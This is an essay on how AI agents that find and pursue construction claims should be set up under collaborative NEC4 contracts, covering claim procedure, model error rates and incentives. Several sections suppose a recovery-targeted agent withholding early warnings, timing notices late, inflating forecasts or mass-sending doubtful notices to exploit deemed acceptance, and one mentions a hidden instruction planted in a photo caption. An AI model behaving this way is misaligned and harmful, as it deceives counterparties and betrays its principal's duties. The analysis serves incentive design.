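# Whose interests an AI contract agent should serve in a collaborative contract

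## Claims, collaborative contracts and AI contract agents

A construction claim is a demand under a building contract for extra money or time. The contractor, which does the building, usually makes the claim against the client, the company or public body that ordered the work. Preparing a claim means checking a long contract against months of site diaries, emails and work schedules. Construction companies have begun to use AI agents to look for events that could support a claim and to draft the paperwork. Many of these contracts also oblige the two sides to co-operate, so whoever sets up an agent for one side has to decide how far that obligation should limit the claims the agent pursues.

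### Why the price and the date change

Unlike a car buyer, who chooses a finished product, the buyer of a hospital wing pays for something that nobody has built before, on ground that nobody has fully seen. *Auctions Versus Negotiations in Procurement* (Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis, 2003), an economic study of private building contracts in Northern California, describes the usual ways plans fail: drawings turn out not to work in the field, the soil differs from the survey, the architect misses a local regulation, or bad weather stops work. Clients also change what they want. In each of six earlier studies the paper summarises, more than half of the projects had changes of at least two percent of the cost. Changes of five percent or more were less common but came up regularly.

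In *Incentives versus Transaction Costs*, Bajari and Tadelis (2001) model a client's choice of how thorough to make the drawings as a trade-off between the cost of a complete design and the cost of renegotiating an incomplete one. In the simplified version that Bajari and colleagues use, the design costs d(τ, T), where τ is the probability that the drawings and instructions cover whatever happens on site and T is the complexity of the project. That cost rises with both τ and T, and each further gain in τ costs more when T is high. The client of a complex project will therefore tend to choose a τ well below 1 and accept a probability of 1 − τ that the plans fail.

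The cost of a failure depends partly on how the client pays. Under a cost-plus contract, the client reimburses the contractor's costs and adds a fee, so extra work causes little argument. Under a fixed-price contract, the contractor has agreed to do the described work for a set sum and will not do more without more pay, so each change has to be negotiated. The client may suspect bad workmanship, while the contractor may blame the client's poor planning.

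Economists call an agreement with such gaps an incomplete contract. Oliver Hart shared the 2016 Nobel prize in economics partly for showing that a contract that cannot cover every eventuality has to specify who decides when the parties disagree (Nobel Prize, *Popular information*, 2016). Building contracts commonly give the first decision to a contract administrator, often the architect in the United States, who certifies payments and assesses claims. The client usually pays the administrator, which gives contractors a reason to doubt a decision to refuse a claim.

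HKA's *Powering through Uncertainty* (2026) covers 2,410 projects in 122 countries on which the firm's consultants had investigated claims and disputes. On average, the money claimed equalled a third of a project's budget, and the extra time claimed equalled two-thirds of its planned schedule. Design failures were a factor on 40.5% of the projects and changes of scope on 33.4%. HKA's consultants study projects in trouble, so ordinary building jobs should fare much better.

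### The life of a claim

The NEC contracts, a British family of standard forms that began in the 1990s as the New Engineering Contract, set out the steps of a claim in unusual detail. In the main building contract of the current edition, NEC4, the contract administrator is called the project manager. A compensation event is NEC's name for an event that can change the price or the completion date. According to NEC's guide for new users, *Compensation events*, the standard list has 21 of them, including an instruction to change the work, late access to the site and unexpected physical conditions.

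NEC's *Compensation events for 'physical conditions'* describes a contractor's crew that hits an unexpected brick structure while digging. Breaking it out takes special equipment and more time than the agreed schedule allows. Without a clause for this, the contractor would bear most of the risk at common law. NEC contracts share the risk so that bidders need not raise their prices to cover hazards that may never appear. The clause applies to physical conditions within the site, except weather, according to NEC's guidance on underground works (NEC, 2025). The contractor must also show that an experienced builder would have thought the obstacle too unlikely to allow for in the price.

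The site staff tell the contractor's commercial manager, who looks after the money on the job, and the commercial manager sends the project manager a notice. A notice is a formal written communication that brings something important to the recipient's attention. NEC4 requires the contractor to send each notice separately from other communications, so a line about bricks in the monthly report is not enough. Wooldridge-Irving's *Understanding the purposes of notifications in NEC4 contracts* explains that this is because people overlook important things when they arrive mixed in with others.

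The contractor has eight weeks to send the notice, starting, as NEC explains, on the day it becomes aware that the event has happened. After that, a clause known as a time bar removes the contractor's right to extra money and time, however good the claim. The bar does not apply to events that the project manager causes, such as an instruction or a changed decision. *Notifying early warnings and notifying compensation events* (2022), a bulletin from the civil engineering contractors' trade association CECA, defends the bar even though it applies to CECA's own members. The bulletin argues that without it, a contractor could wait until the end of a project to present many claims that the client had never had a chance to consider or budget for.

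The project manager now has one week to decide whether the bricks count as a compensation event. If they do, the contractor has three weeks to submit a quotation for the extra cost and the delay, either of which may be zero. In some cases, such as when the contractor misses this deadline, the project manager makes the assessment instead. Once the two sides have a final figure, they adjust the price and the programme, and the client pays the extra sum with the other money due.

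Silence has consequences for the client too. According to NEC's guide for new users, a notice that the project manager has not answered within the week is treated as accepted, even if the event does not strictly qualify. The International Bar Association's *NEC3 clause 63.1* gives the fuller rule for the previous edition, which gives project managers more time. The contractor must first send a written reminder, and the notice is treated as accepted only after two more weeks without a reply. Under British legislation, a client who intends to pay less than the sum notified as due must also give notice of that, and NEC4 requires this at least seven days before the final date for payment. A client who misses that deadline owes the full sum.

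If the project manager rejects the claim and the contractor disputes the rejection, senior people from both companies try to settle it. Higgins and Hughes-D'Aeth (2017) write in *NEC4* that the fourth edition added this meeting of senior representatives. If they can't settle the claim, it goes to an adjudicator, an independent person who makes a quick decision that binds the parties unless a court or arbitrator later overturns it.

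A recent dispute over an operating theatre at Maidstone Hospital shows how much can depend on these steps. The contractor, Premier Modular, argued that the hospital's NHS trust had to provide a permanent water main by 30 October 2023 and did not do so until 20 February 2024, as Mills & Reeve report. The trust agreed that it was responsible for the water main. It denied that the contract set a date for providing it and disputed Premier's notice, according to Gowling WLG's *TCC refuses to enforce adjudicator's decision for breach of natural justice*. In February 2026 an adjudicator awarded Premier £1,655,385.49. The court declined to enforce the award summarily because the trust had a real prospect of showing that the adjudicator had relied on a point neither side had argued (Vernon and Patel, 2026, *No enforcement where decision is based on matter not addressed*). The court did not decide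 whether Premier was owed the money.

### Early warnings

NEC contracts also require the contractor and the project manager to notify each other as soon as they become aware of a matter that could raise the cost, delay the work or impair the finished building. This notice, called an early warning, can come before any claim exists. For example, the contractor gives an early warning if old maps suggest that something may be buried under the site. If the digger has already struck brick, the contractor notifies a compensation event and need not give an early warning first.

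An NEC trainer tells a true story about what a contractor lost by not giving a warning. The client had promised electric power at a certain point on the site, but when the crew plugged in, there was none. They hired a generator and carried on without telling anyone. Seven weeks later, a week inside the usual time bar, the contractor's commercial manager noticed the generator and claimed its cost of £7,000. Had the crew warned the project manager, they would have learned of another supply 20 metres away. Under the contract, such a claim is valued as if the contractor had given the warning, so the contractor received £50, the price of 20 metres of cable at £2.50 a metre.

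### What makes a contract collaborative

A collaborative contract obliges the parties to co-operate, and often to share information, risk or savings. Martin Barnes, the engineer behind the first NEC contract, wrote it to counter the habit of bidding low and making the profit on claims (Barnard, *Can collaborative contracting really get complex projects built better?*). Clause 10.2 of NEC4 requires the parties to "act in a spirit of mutual trust and co-operation", though the legal effect of those words is somewhat disputed. The previous edition put the duty to follow the contract and the duty to co-operate in a single clause. According to GMH Planning's review of the changes, *NEC4 Engineering and Construction Contract ECC* (2017), the drafters split that clause in two to stress that the parties must do both.

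A contractor can co-operate under NEC4 and still make claims. The client takes on a share of the risk through compensation events, and a contractor who notifies one promptly is doing what the contract requires.

Alliance contracts go further by having the parties share gains and losses and largely give up claims against each other. In June 2018 NEC launched one that the client and its main suppliers all sign. A board on which each of them has a seat takes most decisions unanimously. The client pays the suppliers' costs as the contract defines them, and all the members share any overspend or saving against the alliance's overall budget. Members cannot claim against each other except in a few cases, chiefly deliberate breach. Lawyers at Pinsent Masons call this a "no blame no claim" provision. Wooldridge-Irving notes that the contract also has no equivalent of the eight-week time bar.

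An agent built to find claims would have little to do under such terms. It may have more to do under the Project Alliance Contract, the successor NEC has announced for the last quarter of 2026. That contract keeps early warnings and compensation events and makes "no blame, no claim" optional.

### AI agents, principals and counterparties

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal with little human direction, through steps such as planning, searching files, writing documents and checking the results. Today, most are built on large language models. Construction software companies now routinely call their products "agentic", and Samsami warns that the term risks becoming a marketing label for anything from fixed workflow automation to systems that plan, monitor and re-plan on their own. Here, a contract agent is an AI system that monitors a contract and project records for one party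 and drafts, sends or negotiates notices and claims. That party is the agent's principal, and the other party to the contract is the counterparty. The principal can be the contractor or the client, who could use an agent to look for late notices that would defeat a claim.

*LLM Agents in Law* (2026), a survey, reports growing commercial use of agents for reviewing and drafting contracts. In construction, vendors promise claim capture, which means finding every event that could support a claim and turning it into one. Nomic's *AI Claims Management* gives the example of an AI system that finds 14 unnoticed grounds for extra payment in three months of project correspondence. This example is a sales illustration and does not measure typical performance. HKA's chief executive, Steve Culp, said in October 2026 that the industry had not yet been able to absorb the potential benefits of AI.

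### The question

Suppose a contractor signs an NEC4 contract, promises mutual trust and co-operation, and sets up an agent whose success is measured by the money it recovers. This measure might be the score the developer used in training or the target in the agent's instructions. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that people whose pay depends on what is easy to measure may neglect the rest of the job, as teachers may neglect creativity when their salaries depend on test scores. Whether AI agents behave the same way is a question for experiments, but a company choosing what to reward faces the same problem, because recovered money is easier to count than a client's trust. The agent could serve the principal's immediate gain, the duties the principal owes, or the continuing relationship with the counterparty.

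The principal's immediate gain is the money or time it can get from the current claim. When the crew hits the brick structure, prompt and accurate notice serves both that gain and the contract. In the generator case, if the agent asks for £7,000 without mentioning that nobody warned the client, it serves the principal's immediate gain but not the contract.

The principal's duties include giving early warning and keeping the wider promise to co-operate. Fulfilling them is often in the principal's own interest, since a contractor who warns in time protects a later claim from being cut to £50. But because the project manager must reply by set deadlines, an agent could send doubtful notices in bulk and wait for one to go unanswered, which could win money for events that do not qualify.

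The continuing relationship covers the rest of the current job and the chance of winning the next one. Early, honest notices help it by sparing the client surprises. Yet NEC acknowledges that contractors have a financial incentive to give early warning of everything, however small or unlikely, and an agent can do so with almost no effort, until the project manager does little but reply. A contractor who stays silent to avoid conflict may breach the duty to warn, and can also lose a valid claim after eight weeks of silence.

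## How an AI agent finds and pursues claims

Making a claim takes several steps, from reading the contract to agreeing a price, and a company can lose a good claim at any of them. *Leveraging AI for Improved Contracting and Procurement in Mining* (Culvenor and Gyngell, 2025) describes a mining contractor that failed at an early step. The ground was worse than the tender documents had described, productivity fell, and the job went from a 15% margin to a 10% loss. The contract allowed extra payment for such ground if the contractor notified the client within seven days and left the ground largely undisturbed until the client could inspect it. The site team did not understand this clause, and the contractor gave notice only after two months of losses, when its head office recognised the claim. The client agreed to pay for future work but refused to pay for the previous two months, which cost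 the contractor about $400,000 in profit.

Culvenor and Gyngell, of the company Hevi, argue that software checking each daily report against the contract would have caught the problem in time. They did not test such software on the mine's records, so they have not shown how much of the $400,000 loss it would have recovered.

### Reading the contract

An agent starts by indexing the signed terms, drawings, specifications and every later amendment, so that a search for notice periods finds the right clauses. Later documents often replace parts of earlier ones. McGifford (2026) explains in *NEC Contracts* that a client using an NEC contract chooses from standard options and can add its own amendments, known as Z clauses. If a Z clause cut the usual eight weeks for notifying a claim to four, an agent that had indexed only the standard form would work to a deadline four weeks too late.

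In *From Chatbots to Coordinated Agents*, Samsami (2026) tested this weakness on an invented bridge repair specification with 16 sections and six addenda that each changed one value or procedure. When the index held only the original sections, the system answered none of the six questions that depended on an addendum. Adding the addenda to the index raised the number answered to three, and ranking new text above the text it replaced raised it to six. But that ranking also reduced the number of questions the system answered about easily confused sections from seven of eight to five.

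Models also miss clauses and invent them. *LegalHalluLens* (Yadav and Gurugubelli, 2026) tested four models on 510 commercial contracts, asking them to find 41 types of clause. GPT-5.2 missed 11.6% of the clauses that were present and reported a clause in 11.8% of the cases where there was none. Gemini 3 Flash missed only 4.5% but invented a clause in 19.1% of the cases where there was none. A contractor can lose a claim because the model missed a clause, or make a baseless claim because it invented one. An older benchmark, *ContractEval* (2025), found that leading commercial models wrongly reported "no related clause" in about 1% to 7% of cases, and one small model did so in more than 30%. Developers have since replaced these models, so the kinds of error they made are a better guide to current models than the error rates.

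In *AI vs. Humans*, Evenchik (2026) compared AI summaries of contracts with the contracts themselves and found that the software did not comment on language that was vague or shifted risk.

Document Crunch, an Atlanta company founded in 2019, sells software for this kind of reading. The company says in *The AI Risk Intelligence Platform* (2026) that the software reads contracts, specifications and addenda together and checks every answer against the source. Software can do this step with little human help once someone has supplied the right documents. A missing addendum may be the hardest error to notice afterwards.

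### Extracting duties and deadlines

The agent uses the clauses to list who must do what, by when, and what happens if they do not. For the mine, one entry would include a seven-day deadline for giving notice and a duty to leave the ground alone. If the agent recorded only the deadline, it could send notice on time for a claim the crew had already spoiled by disturbing the ground.

Models often drop or alter conditions. For the clauses that the models found, Yadav and Gurugubelli used another AI model to compare the extracted text with experts' annotations under a strict rubric. It marked 65% to 74% of obligations and amounts as wrong, compared with 29% to 35% of dates and periods. Most of the errors concerned the scope of the clause, so these figures do not mean that the models misread two-thirds of the amounts.

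To work out a deadline, an agent has to find the rule, identify the event that starts the time limit and calculate the date. In *Time as Structure*, Zhyrko, Verberne and Han (2026) tested language models on all three steps, using seven rulings about late claims in British employment tribunals. GPT-5.4 used the right counting convention every time, but in two of its seven answers it worked out that the claim was late and then reported that it was in time. Three GPT models made this mistake in six of 21 answers, and none made the opposite mistake. A company relying on such an answer would think it could still bring a claim after the deadline had passed.

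Zhyrko and colleagues then had a model extract the dates and used ordinary code for the counting. They changed the dismissal dates in the tribunal cases to generate 427 variations. On the variations that both methods answered, a small model combined with code was right 90.2% of the time, compared with 61.2% for the same model alone. The combined system gave no answer in a third of the cases, usually because it could not identify which event started the time limit.

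That choice can be hard for people too. The mine's ground deteriorated slowly, so the seven days might have started with the first poor daily report or with the first week that nobody could explain as ordinary variation. An agent can show a person the candidate dates or use the earliest one.

### Scanning the records

The agent now compares the list of duties with what happens on site. It uses daily reports, emails, photographs, meeting minutes and the programme to flag events that someone should look at. At the mine, a fall in productivity together with a comment about poor ground would have been enough to trigger a flag.

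AI makes this search much cheaper. ThinkSet's *Construction Disputes in 2025* (2025) gives the consultancy BRG's own figures for a dispute with 100,000 project emails. Lawyers would need seven weeks and about $216,000 to review the emails by hand, whereas AI and expert analysts could do it in four working days for about $27,000. At that price, a contractor can afford to search the records during the job, while it can still give notice on time.

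The records an agent searches may be incomplete. Laging (2026) points out in *AI won't reduce construction disputes unless documentation improves* that site staff exchange critical instructions in quick calls and WhatsApp messages, which may never reach those records. If an AI summary leaves out the effect of a delay, it weakens the evidence for a later claim. Laging has a commercial interest in this problem, having co-founded a company that sells documentation software, but the gap in the records seems plausible.

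Files from outsiders can also carry hidden instructions. Samsami gives the hypothetical case of a bridge project where a photo's caption contains a hidden instruction to the AI system reading it. A contract agent reads a lot of material from the counterparty, so its developer must make sure it treats that text as evidence and does not obey it.

Procore, a large supplier of construction management software, bought the AI company Datagrid in January 2026. The trade news site Construction Dive reports that Datagrid's agents do deep searches, scope checks, audits and daily reports. Procore promises that they will draft requests for information and "autonomously" manage reviews of submittals, the documents and samples that contractors send for approval. Both tasks use the same files as a claim, but Procore's announcement does not mention agents that submit claims.

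### Matching events to clauses

A flagged event is a claim only if it fits one of the contract's grounds. The agent takes the event and the clauses and proposes a ground, with the facts for and against it. For an unexpected cable under an NEC4 contract, the ground would be physical conditions. Under clause 60.2, the project manager judges the claim on the assumption that the contractor took into account the information supplied about the site, what a visual inspection would reveal, and anything else an experienced contractor could reasonably be expected to know. The agent therefore has to check whether any drawing in the tender documents shows the cable. If it looks only for supporting facts, it may miss such a drawing and produce a persuasive claim that fails when the client finds the drawing.

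Samsami's review, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Agents in Construction* (2026), rates the use of language-model agents in project and contract management as "emerging", meaning the evidence comes from early studies or pilots. Such limited evidence is a reason to have someone who knows the contract check each ground for a claim that an agent proposes.

### Drafting the notice

Document Crunch released a tool for this step in October 2024. According to *Introducing Notice Builder* (Document Crunch, 2024), the user picks a type of event, describes what happened, marks whether it affects the scope, schedule or cost, and explains what the team has done about it. The software uses the project's contract to draft a notice, leaving marked gaps for details such as dates and supporting records. The user edits the draft, looks up where and how to send it, and sends it. A person therefore identifies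 the event and decides whether to notify the client.

In June 2026 Document Crunch still described its notices as "ready for review". By then Trimble, a large maker of construction and positioning technology, had agreed to buy it. ENR's *Trimble Acquires Document Crunch, Plans to Integrate Agentic AI Contract Review* reports that more than 500 general contractors and construction managers had used the software on over 10,000 projects. According to Construction Dive, Trimble plans to automatically transfer obligations and payment terms from the contract to the software contractors use to run jobs and pay bills. A site manager could then get a reminder about a notice without opening the contract.

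Drafts can be wrong in form as well as substance. An NEC early warning does not count as notice of a compensation event, even if both concern the same cable, so an agent may have to send both. A draft may also blame the client for a delay that the records only partly explain. Samsami suggests a separate step that checks the story, the costs and the schedule against the relevant clause before a manager sees the draft. This roughly doubles the computing cost of each document, but the added cost is small compared with that of a bad claim.

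Josh Levy, Document Crunch's chief executive and a former construction lawyer, recalls a large hospital project where the owner's representative asked the contractor not to send notices because the owner disliked them. The owner later dismissed the representative, then refused to recognise the delays because it had received no notice. Levy says this cost the contractor millions of dollars. He has an obvious interest in telling the story, but it shows how informal trust can fail when the person who gave an assurance leaves.

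### Pricing and negotiating

The agent needs timesheets, invoices, hire rates and the current programme to prepare a quotation for a compensation event. Under NEC4, the price is the actual cost of work done by a "dividing date", plus the forecast cost of work not yet done and the contractor's fee. When the project manager has instructed a change, the dividing date is the date of the instruction, according to Fenwick Elliott's *Forecast or fantasy*. McGifford explains that the extra time depends on how far the event pushes back planned completion in the last programme the project manager accepted.

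The arithmetic in a claim is easier than the forecast, though an agent can still charge the same excavator to two claims or measure a delay against an old programme. The forecast leaves the most room for judgment. If breaking out an obstruction could take six to ten days, an agent could always choose ten and defend the choice each time. The price is final once the parties have implemented the change, so the client may pay for days that nobody worked.

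Software agents already negotiate in other industries. Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between AI agents acting as buyer and seller. The buyer knew the likely demand for a product, the seller did not, and the two had to settle on a quantity and a payment. The agents reached agreement in 98.9% of negotiations but took an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical benchmark. The weakest group of models accepted a deal that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest group never did.

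Each agent's prompt stated how costly delay was for each side, and these figures accounted for 90% of the variation that the experiment's design produced in the split. A company can therefore make its agent hold out longer than the company's circumstances justify. Liang and Xu studied a sale with no history and no duty to co-operate, so their results are a poor guide to how construction claims would settle. The results do suggest that a contractor should decide how hard its agent bargains instead of leaving this to the default prompt. The contractor should also have ordinary software reject any deal that loses money.

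### What a target of recovered money changes

Better models should make many of these errors less often. They won't correct a badly chosen target, though, and a more capable agent may pursue that target more effectively.

When a client pays £10,000 on a claim, the contractor gains what the client loses, so together they are no better or worse off. Their joint position depends on the cost of the work, the length of the delay and the hours people spend on the claim. If an AI agent's target is the amount of money it recovers, that target includes the £10,000 but none of these other factors.

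A recovery target affects which events the agent reports. The site records also contain events that cost the contractor money, but the target gives the agent no reason to look for them. NEC's table of obligations and remedies shows that, under NEC4, the contractor pays the client's costs when a failed test has to be repeated, and may also have to pay when it misses a key date. The target also gives the agent no reason to report good news. Early warnings are compulsory only for threats, but NEC's *Early warnings, an introduction* (2025) says that either side may also use one to raise an opportunity. If the agent finds a cheaper way to build a wall and the saving would go to the client, telling the client adds nothing to the agent's score.

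The target can also lead the agent to delay notices. Under the eight-week limit, a notice on day 55 preserves the claim as well as one on day 2, but by day 55 the client may have lost most of the chances to reduce the cost, and a larger cost makes a larger claim. The target also gives the agent a reason to submit the highest forecast it can defend.

An AI agent increases the number of claims because drafting each one costs so little. Suppose a doubtful notice has a 2% chance of succeeding and is worth £5,000 if it does. On average it brings in £100, and an agent can write it for pennies. The project manager may spend two hours answering it. Quotations add time pressure. Under NEC4, a project manager who does not reply to a quotation within two weeks, and then does not answer a reminder within two more, is treated as having accepted it.

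Businesses that deal with consumers already see something similar. Mohamed and Curran (2026), in *When AI-Generated Letters, Complaints, and Claims Become Litigation Pressure*, report that AI helps opportunistic claimants produce polished demands in large numbers, which raises the cost of defence even when the claims lack support. Construction companies may be more restrained because they have more to lose from a bad reputation than a one-off claimant does. Human review by the contractor helps only if the reviewer has time for it, and one commercial manager approving 80 notices a week is unlikely to read them closely. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) on Construction Projects* recommends stating review capacity as a number, alongside the amount of AI output to be reviewed.

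### When finding claims early is co-operation

A client can also benefit from an agent that finds valid claims quickly. NEC argues that the time bar supports collaboration because it makes both sides keep reviewing the project and deal with extra time and money as events arise. It also argues that using the contract's remedies isn't adversarial, since the parties have agreed to act as the contract states. NEC publishes the contracts, so it can be expected to defend them, but early information is useful whoever supplies it. At the mine, the client might have chosen another route through better ground if it had heard about the problem in the first week.

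CECA's *Early Warnings and Liability for Not Notifying* (2021) gives an example of a warning from the client's side. A project manager who knows that some drawings will be late can warn the contractor, who can then say which ones the crew needs first. If the designers finish those first, the late drawings may cause little or no delay. A client's agent could watch for such problems just as a contractor's could.

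NEC advises sending an early warning if in doubt. Early warnings need no reply, although the project manager has to enter each one in a register. Many early warnings are therefore less of a burden than many claims, provided each warning describes something that could really happen. An agent could send early warnings freely and still wait for good evidence before making a claim, but a recovery target rewards it only for claims.

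### The uncharted cable

In an invented example, a contractor's agent compares a new site photograph with the drawings and spots a cable that isn't on any of them. The crew will reach it in three weeks. If the contractor warns the project manager now, they can reroute a trench for £20,000. If it stays silent, the crew will have to tear out finished work, at an extra cost of £160,000. Nobody is in danger, and the contractor is not to blame for the cable.

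The contract is cost-plus with a 10% fee, which the example treats as pure profit. NEC4 offers both cost-plus and fixed-price contracts.

| What the contractor does | Extra cost | Client pays | Contractor's gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns now | £20,000 | £22,000 | +£2,000 |
| Stays silent, not found out | £160,000 | £176,000 | +£16,000 |
| Stays silent, found out | £160,000 | £22,000 | −£138,000 |

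If nobody finds out, silence earns the contractor another £14,000 and costs the client another £154,000. Together they lose £140,000, the cost of the avoidable work.

The last row shows the effect of the sanction that cut the generator claim to £50, which is what it would have cost if the crew had given a warning. Under clause 61.5, the project manager triggers this sanction by stating that the contractor failed to give a warning that an experienced contractor could have given, and clause 63.7 governs the valuation. When the client reimburses costs, the definition of "disallowed cost" also lets the project manager refuse any cost incurred only because the contractor gave no warning. Either way, the contractor gets the £20,000 that the work should have cost, plus £2,000, and pays the other £140,000.

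Let *p* be the chance that the client finds out. Silence then has an average value of

16,000(1 − *p*) − 138,000*p* = 16,000 − 154,000*p*.

The contractor does better by staying silent only if this exceeds the £2,000 it would earn by warning. That requires *p* to be below 14,000 ÷ 154,000, or 1 in 11.

If the avoidable cost is *A* and the fee rate is *f*, a contractor who stays silent instead of warning gains *fA* if nobody finds out and loses *A* if somebody does. Silence is therefore profitable only when *p*, the chance of discovery, is below *f* ÷ (1 + *f*), whatever the size of *A*. That limit is 1 in 21 at a 5% fee and 1 in 6 at a 20% fee. The sanction is strong because the contractor risks the whole avoidable cost to gain a small percentage of it.

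The deterrent to staying silent weakens if the project manager can prove only part of the saving. CECA describes a £60,000 quotation that falls to £30,000 if a warning would have let the project manager avoid half the cost, but stays at £60,000 if a warning would have made no difference. If the client in the cable example could show that only £70,000 of the £140,000 was avoidable, a contractor caught staying silent would lose £61,000, and silence would be profitable if the chance of being caught was below 2 in 11. The calculation leaves out any future work the contractor would lose.

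A recovery target gives a much worse result. The agent recovers £22,000 if it warns. If it stays silent, it recovers £176,000 if nobody finds out and the same £22,000 if somebody does. Silence therefore never scores lower than warning, however likely discovery is. At a 50% chance of discovery, silence scores £99,000 on average while the contractor loses £61,000 on average. A profit target would correct this conflict between the agent and its principal, but it would still favour silence when the chance of discovery was below 1 in 11.

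The agent's logs make the client more likely to find out. If a foreman notices a cable and says nothing, there may be no trace, but an agent's log may record which photograph it opened, when, and what it found. Samsami warns that an agent's stored memory of safety problems can come out in litigation, and the same could happen to a log about a cable. Suppose the client has a 5% chance of finding out by other means, so that silence is profitable. If the log would prove the matter, a further chance of about 4.3% that the client obtains it would bring the total to 1 in 11. AI has also made it cheaper for the client to search whatever the contractor discloses.

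A contractor could turn the logs off, but it would lose its best evidence that it gave prompt notice of honest claims. The client might still find the photograph, and it need not prove that anyone looked at the photograph, because the test in clause 61.5 is what an experienced contractor could have done. Once the crew has reached the cable, a log can also help show when the eight weeks for claiming began, if the law treats what the agent noticed as something the company knew.

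## How construction claims became adversarial, and what collaborative contracts changed

Contractors searched for claims long before software could help them, partly because of how clients choose whom to hire. The collaborative contracts that AI agents now read were largely a reaction to this habit.

### Low prices and thin margins

A client commonly invites several contractors to price the same job and picks the cheapest. *Planning for Claims* (Rooke, Seymour and Fellows, 2004), which drew on interviews with people in the British construction industry, found that consultants to public bodies felt particular pressure to do this, since any other choice could look corrupt. Contractors typically made a profit of 3% or 4% of turnover. They could operate on such thin margins because building work needs little long-term capital, and because clients paid them in instalments while they made their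 own suppliers wait for payment. The low capital needs also let new companies enter the market and undercut existing ones.

At a 3% margin, a contractor earns £300,000 on a £10 million job, so underestimating costs by that amount wipes out the profit. The contractor can try to recover the money by charging for changes to the work. It may be able to charge more for this extra work than it could have in the tender, because it no longer competes with other bidders and replacing the contractor halfway through would be slow and expensive.

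A party acts opportunistically when it exploits that dependence, or the other side's mistake or ignorance, for a gain the bargain did not give it. A claim for something the drawings left out is not necessarily opportunistic, because the client would have had to pay for it if the drawings had been complete.

Drawings are often incomplete because the client is in a hurry. Rooke and colleagues found public bodies rushing to spend money before the financial year ended, and designers trying to satisfy many groups that wanted different things. One estimator had five days to price some digging into a bank for a tender. In that time the client sent two amendments and then telephoned to change the slope, and the estimator saw the confusion as an opportunity.

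### Planning claims before the work starts

Rooke and colleagues set out to study how the industry was responding to the NEC contract. They recorded 45 hours of interviews with people on seven projects, worth between £1.5 million and £60 million, and with others elsewhere in the industry. They let people talk about their work with little prompting, and also sat in on site meetings.

The same estimator explained how his company planned claims while tendering. The client supplies a bill of quantities, a list of work items and amounts, and each bidder puts a price on each item. If the job needs more of an item than the bill lists, the client pays for the larger amount at the contractor's price. The estimator therefore looked for mistakes in the bill and, without pointing them out, put high prices on items that it understated and low prices, or none, on items that it overstated.

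Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis (2007), in a draft of *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts*, give an American example of this technique, which the trade calls unbalanced bidding. A contractor pricing a road job expects it to need more asphalt and less sidewalk than the client's engineers have estimated:

| Item | Client's estimate | Contractor's forecast | Even price | Skewed price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
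| Asphalt (tons) | 25,000 | 30,000 | $25.00 | $26.60 |
| Sidewalk (square yards) | 10,000 | 7,000 | $9.00 | $5.00 |
| Rumble strips | 50 | 50 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| **Total bid** | | | **$715,250** | **$715,250** |
| **Payment if the forecast is right** | | | **$813,250** | **$833,250** |

The two bids look equally cheap on the day of the tender, but the skewed one brings in $20,000 more.

Contractors can also use the work schedule to set up a claim. An engineer at another large company told Rooke and colleagues that when the client had to get a water main moved, he always scheduled his own work to start the moment the move was due to finish. He said water companies never finished on time, so the client would be liable for the delay. A contractor trying to help would have allowed time for the move to run late.

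Other claims begin during the job. One contractor said he arrived at the office to find colleagues loading all the company's derelict machinery. They were sending it to a site where a long delay was about to begin, so that the company could charge the client for idle equipment.

Some disputes were much less clear-cut. On the site of a demolished brewery, a contractor had accepted responsibility for the state of the ground. The client's survey had shown few obstructions, but a stone slab four inches thick lay three and a half metres under almost the whole site. Most of the test holes had stopped short of it, and the rest had missed it by chance. Removing it cost £20,000. The architect cited the contract, the contractor cited the survey, and work stopped until a new project manager agreed to split the bill. He still thought his company was right, but settled because it was desperate for money.

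Nobody else confirmed the estimator's account of claims planned systematically at tender stage, although he said companies keep such planning from newcomers. Rooke and colleagues could not tell how common the practice was. They thought changing the economics of tendering would not be enough to end it, because people would still know how to do it and could start again when conditions suited.

### What changes cost

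Data on highway contracts give a better idea of the sums involved. The 2007 draft covers 414 paving contracts that Caltrans, California's transport department, awarded in 1999 and 2000, with 1,938 bids from 271 contractors. It compares the estimated quantity of every item with the quantity the contractor used, and records the extra payments and deductions the two sides agreed later.

Bajari and colleagues wanted to measure adaptation costs, meaning all the costs of a change beyond the labour and materials for the changed work. A change can idle crews, disrupt deliveries and lead to weeks of haggling. Nobody records these costs directly, so the researchers inferred them from contractors' bids. If contractors expect to make an extra dollar of profit from later changes, competition should push their bids down by a dollar. For certain kinds of change, bids instead rose by about two dollars for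 each dollar of expected payment. The contractors seemed to expect those changes to cost them more than they brought in.

The study then fits a model of how contractors set prices, which separates adaptation costs from ordinary profit and from the gains of unbalanced bidding. The published version, *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts* (Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis, 2014), puts adaptation costs at 7.5% to 14% of the winning bid, far more than the contractors' markups. The average winning bid in the draft was $3.2 million, so adaptation costs on a contract of that size would be between $240,000 and $448,000. The client pays these costs through higher bids, even if nobody makes an unfair claim.

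Unbalanced bidding mattered little. Bidders priced an item that overran by 10% only about a quarter of one percent higher than they otherwise would have. Caltrans can reject a badly skewed bid and can reopen the price of an item that overruns by more than 25%, so bidders have less to gain from skewing their prices.

A skewed bid may also reflect caution rather than opportunism. In *Scaling Auctions as Insurance*, Bolotnyy and Vasserman (2023) studied bridge maintenance in Massachusetts and found that contractors bid lower prices on the items whose quantities were most uncertain, as a cautious company would to limit its risk.

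The California estimate depends on a model that assumes bidders correctly foresee the changes. The estimate also combines the cost of disruption with the cost of arguing. An AI agent could reduce the cost of paperwork without helping a crew that is waiting for new drawings.

### The Edinburgh trams

In Edinburgh, arguments over changes brought a tram project to a halt. Lord Hardie, a retired judge, led a public inquiry that heard both sides and reported in 2023. According to the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry's *Findings in Fact and Recommendations*, the city council had wanted a line from the airport to Newhaven for no more than £545 million. It left the management to a company it owned, called tie, which had never delivered a major project.

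The plan was to complete the design and move the underground pipes and cables, then sign a construction contract at a firm price. Neither task was complete when tie signed in May 2008 with a consortium of Siemens and the German builder Bilfinger Berger. The trams were the only project tie had left, and it feared losing the government's grant if it delayed, though it never asked ministers whether it would. The inquiry concluded that tie had put its own interests ahead of the council's. Two weeks before signing, the consortium used its strong position to demand another £12 million, threatening to walk away. It got £4.8 million, plus £3.2 million if a planned branch line did not go ahead.

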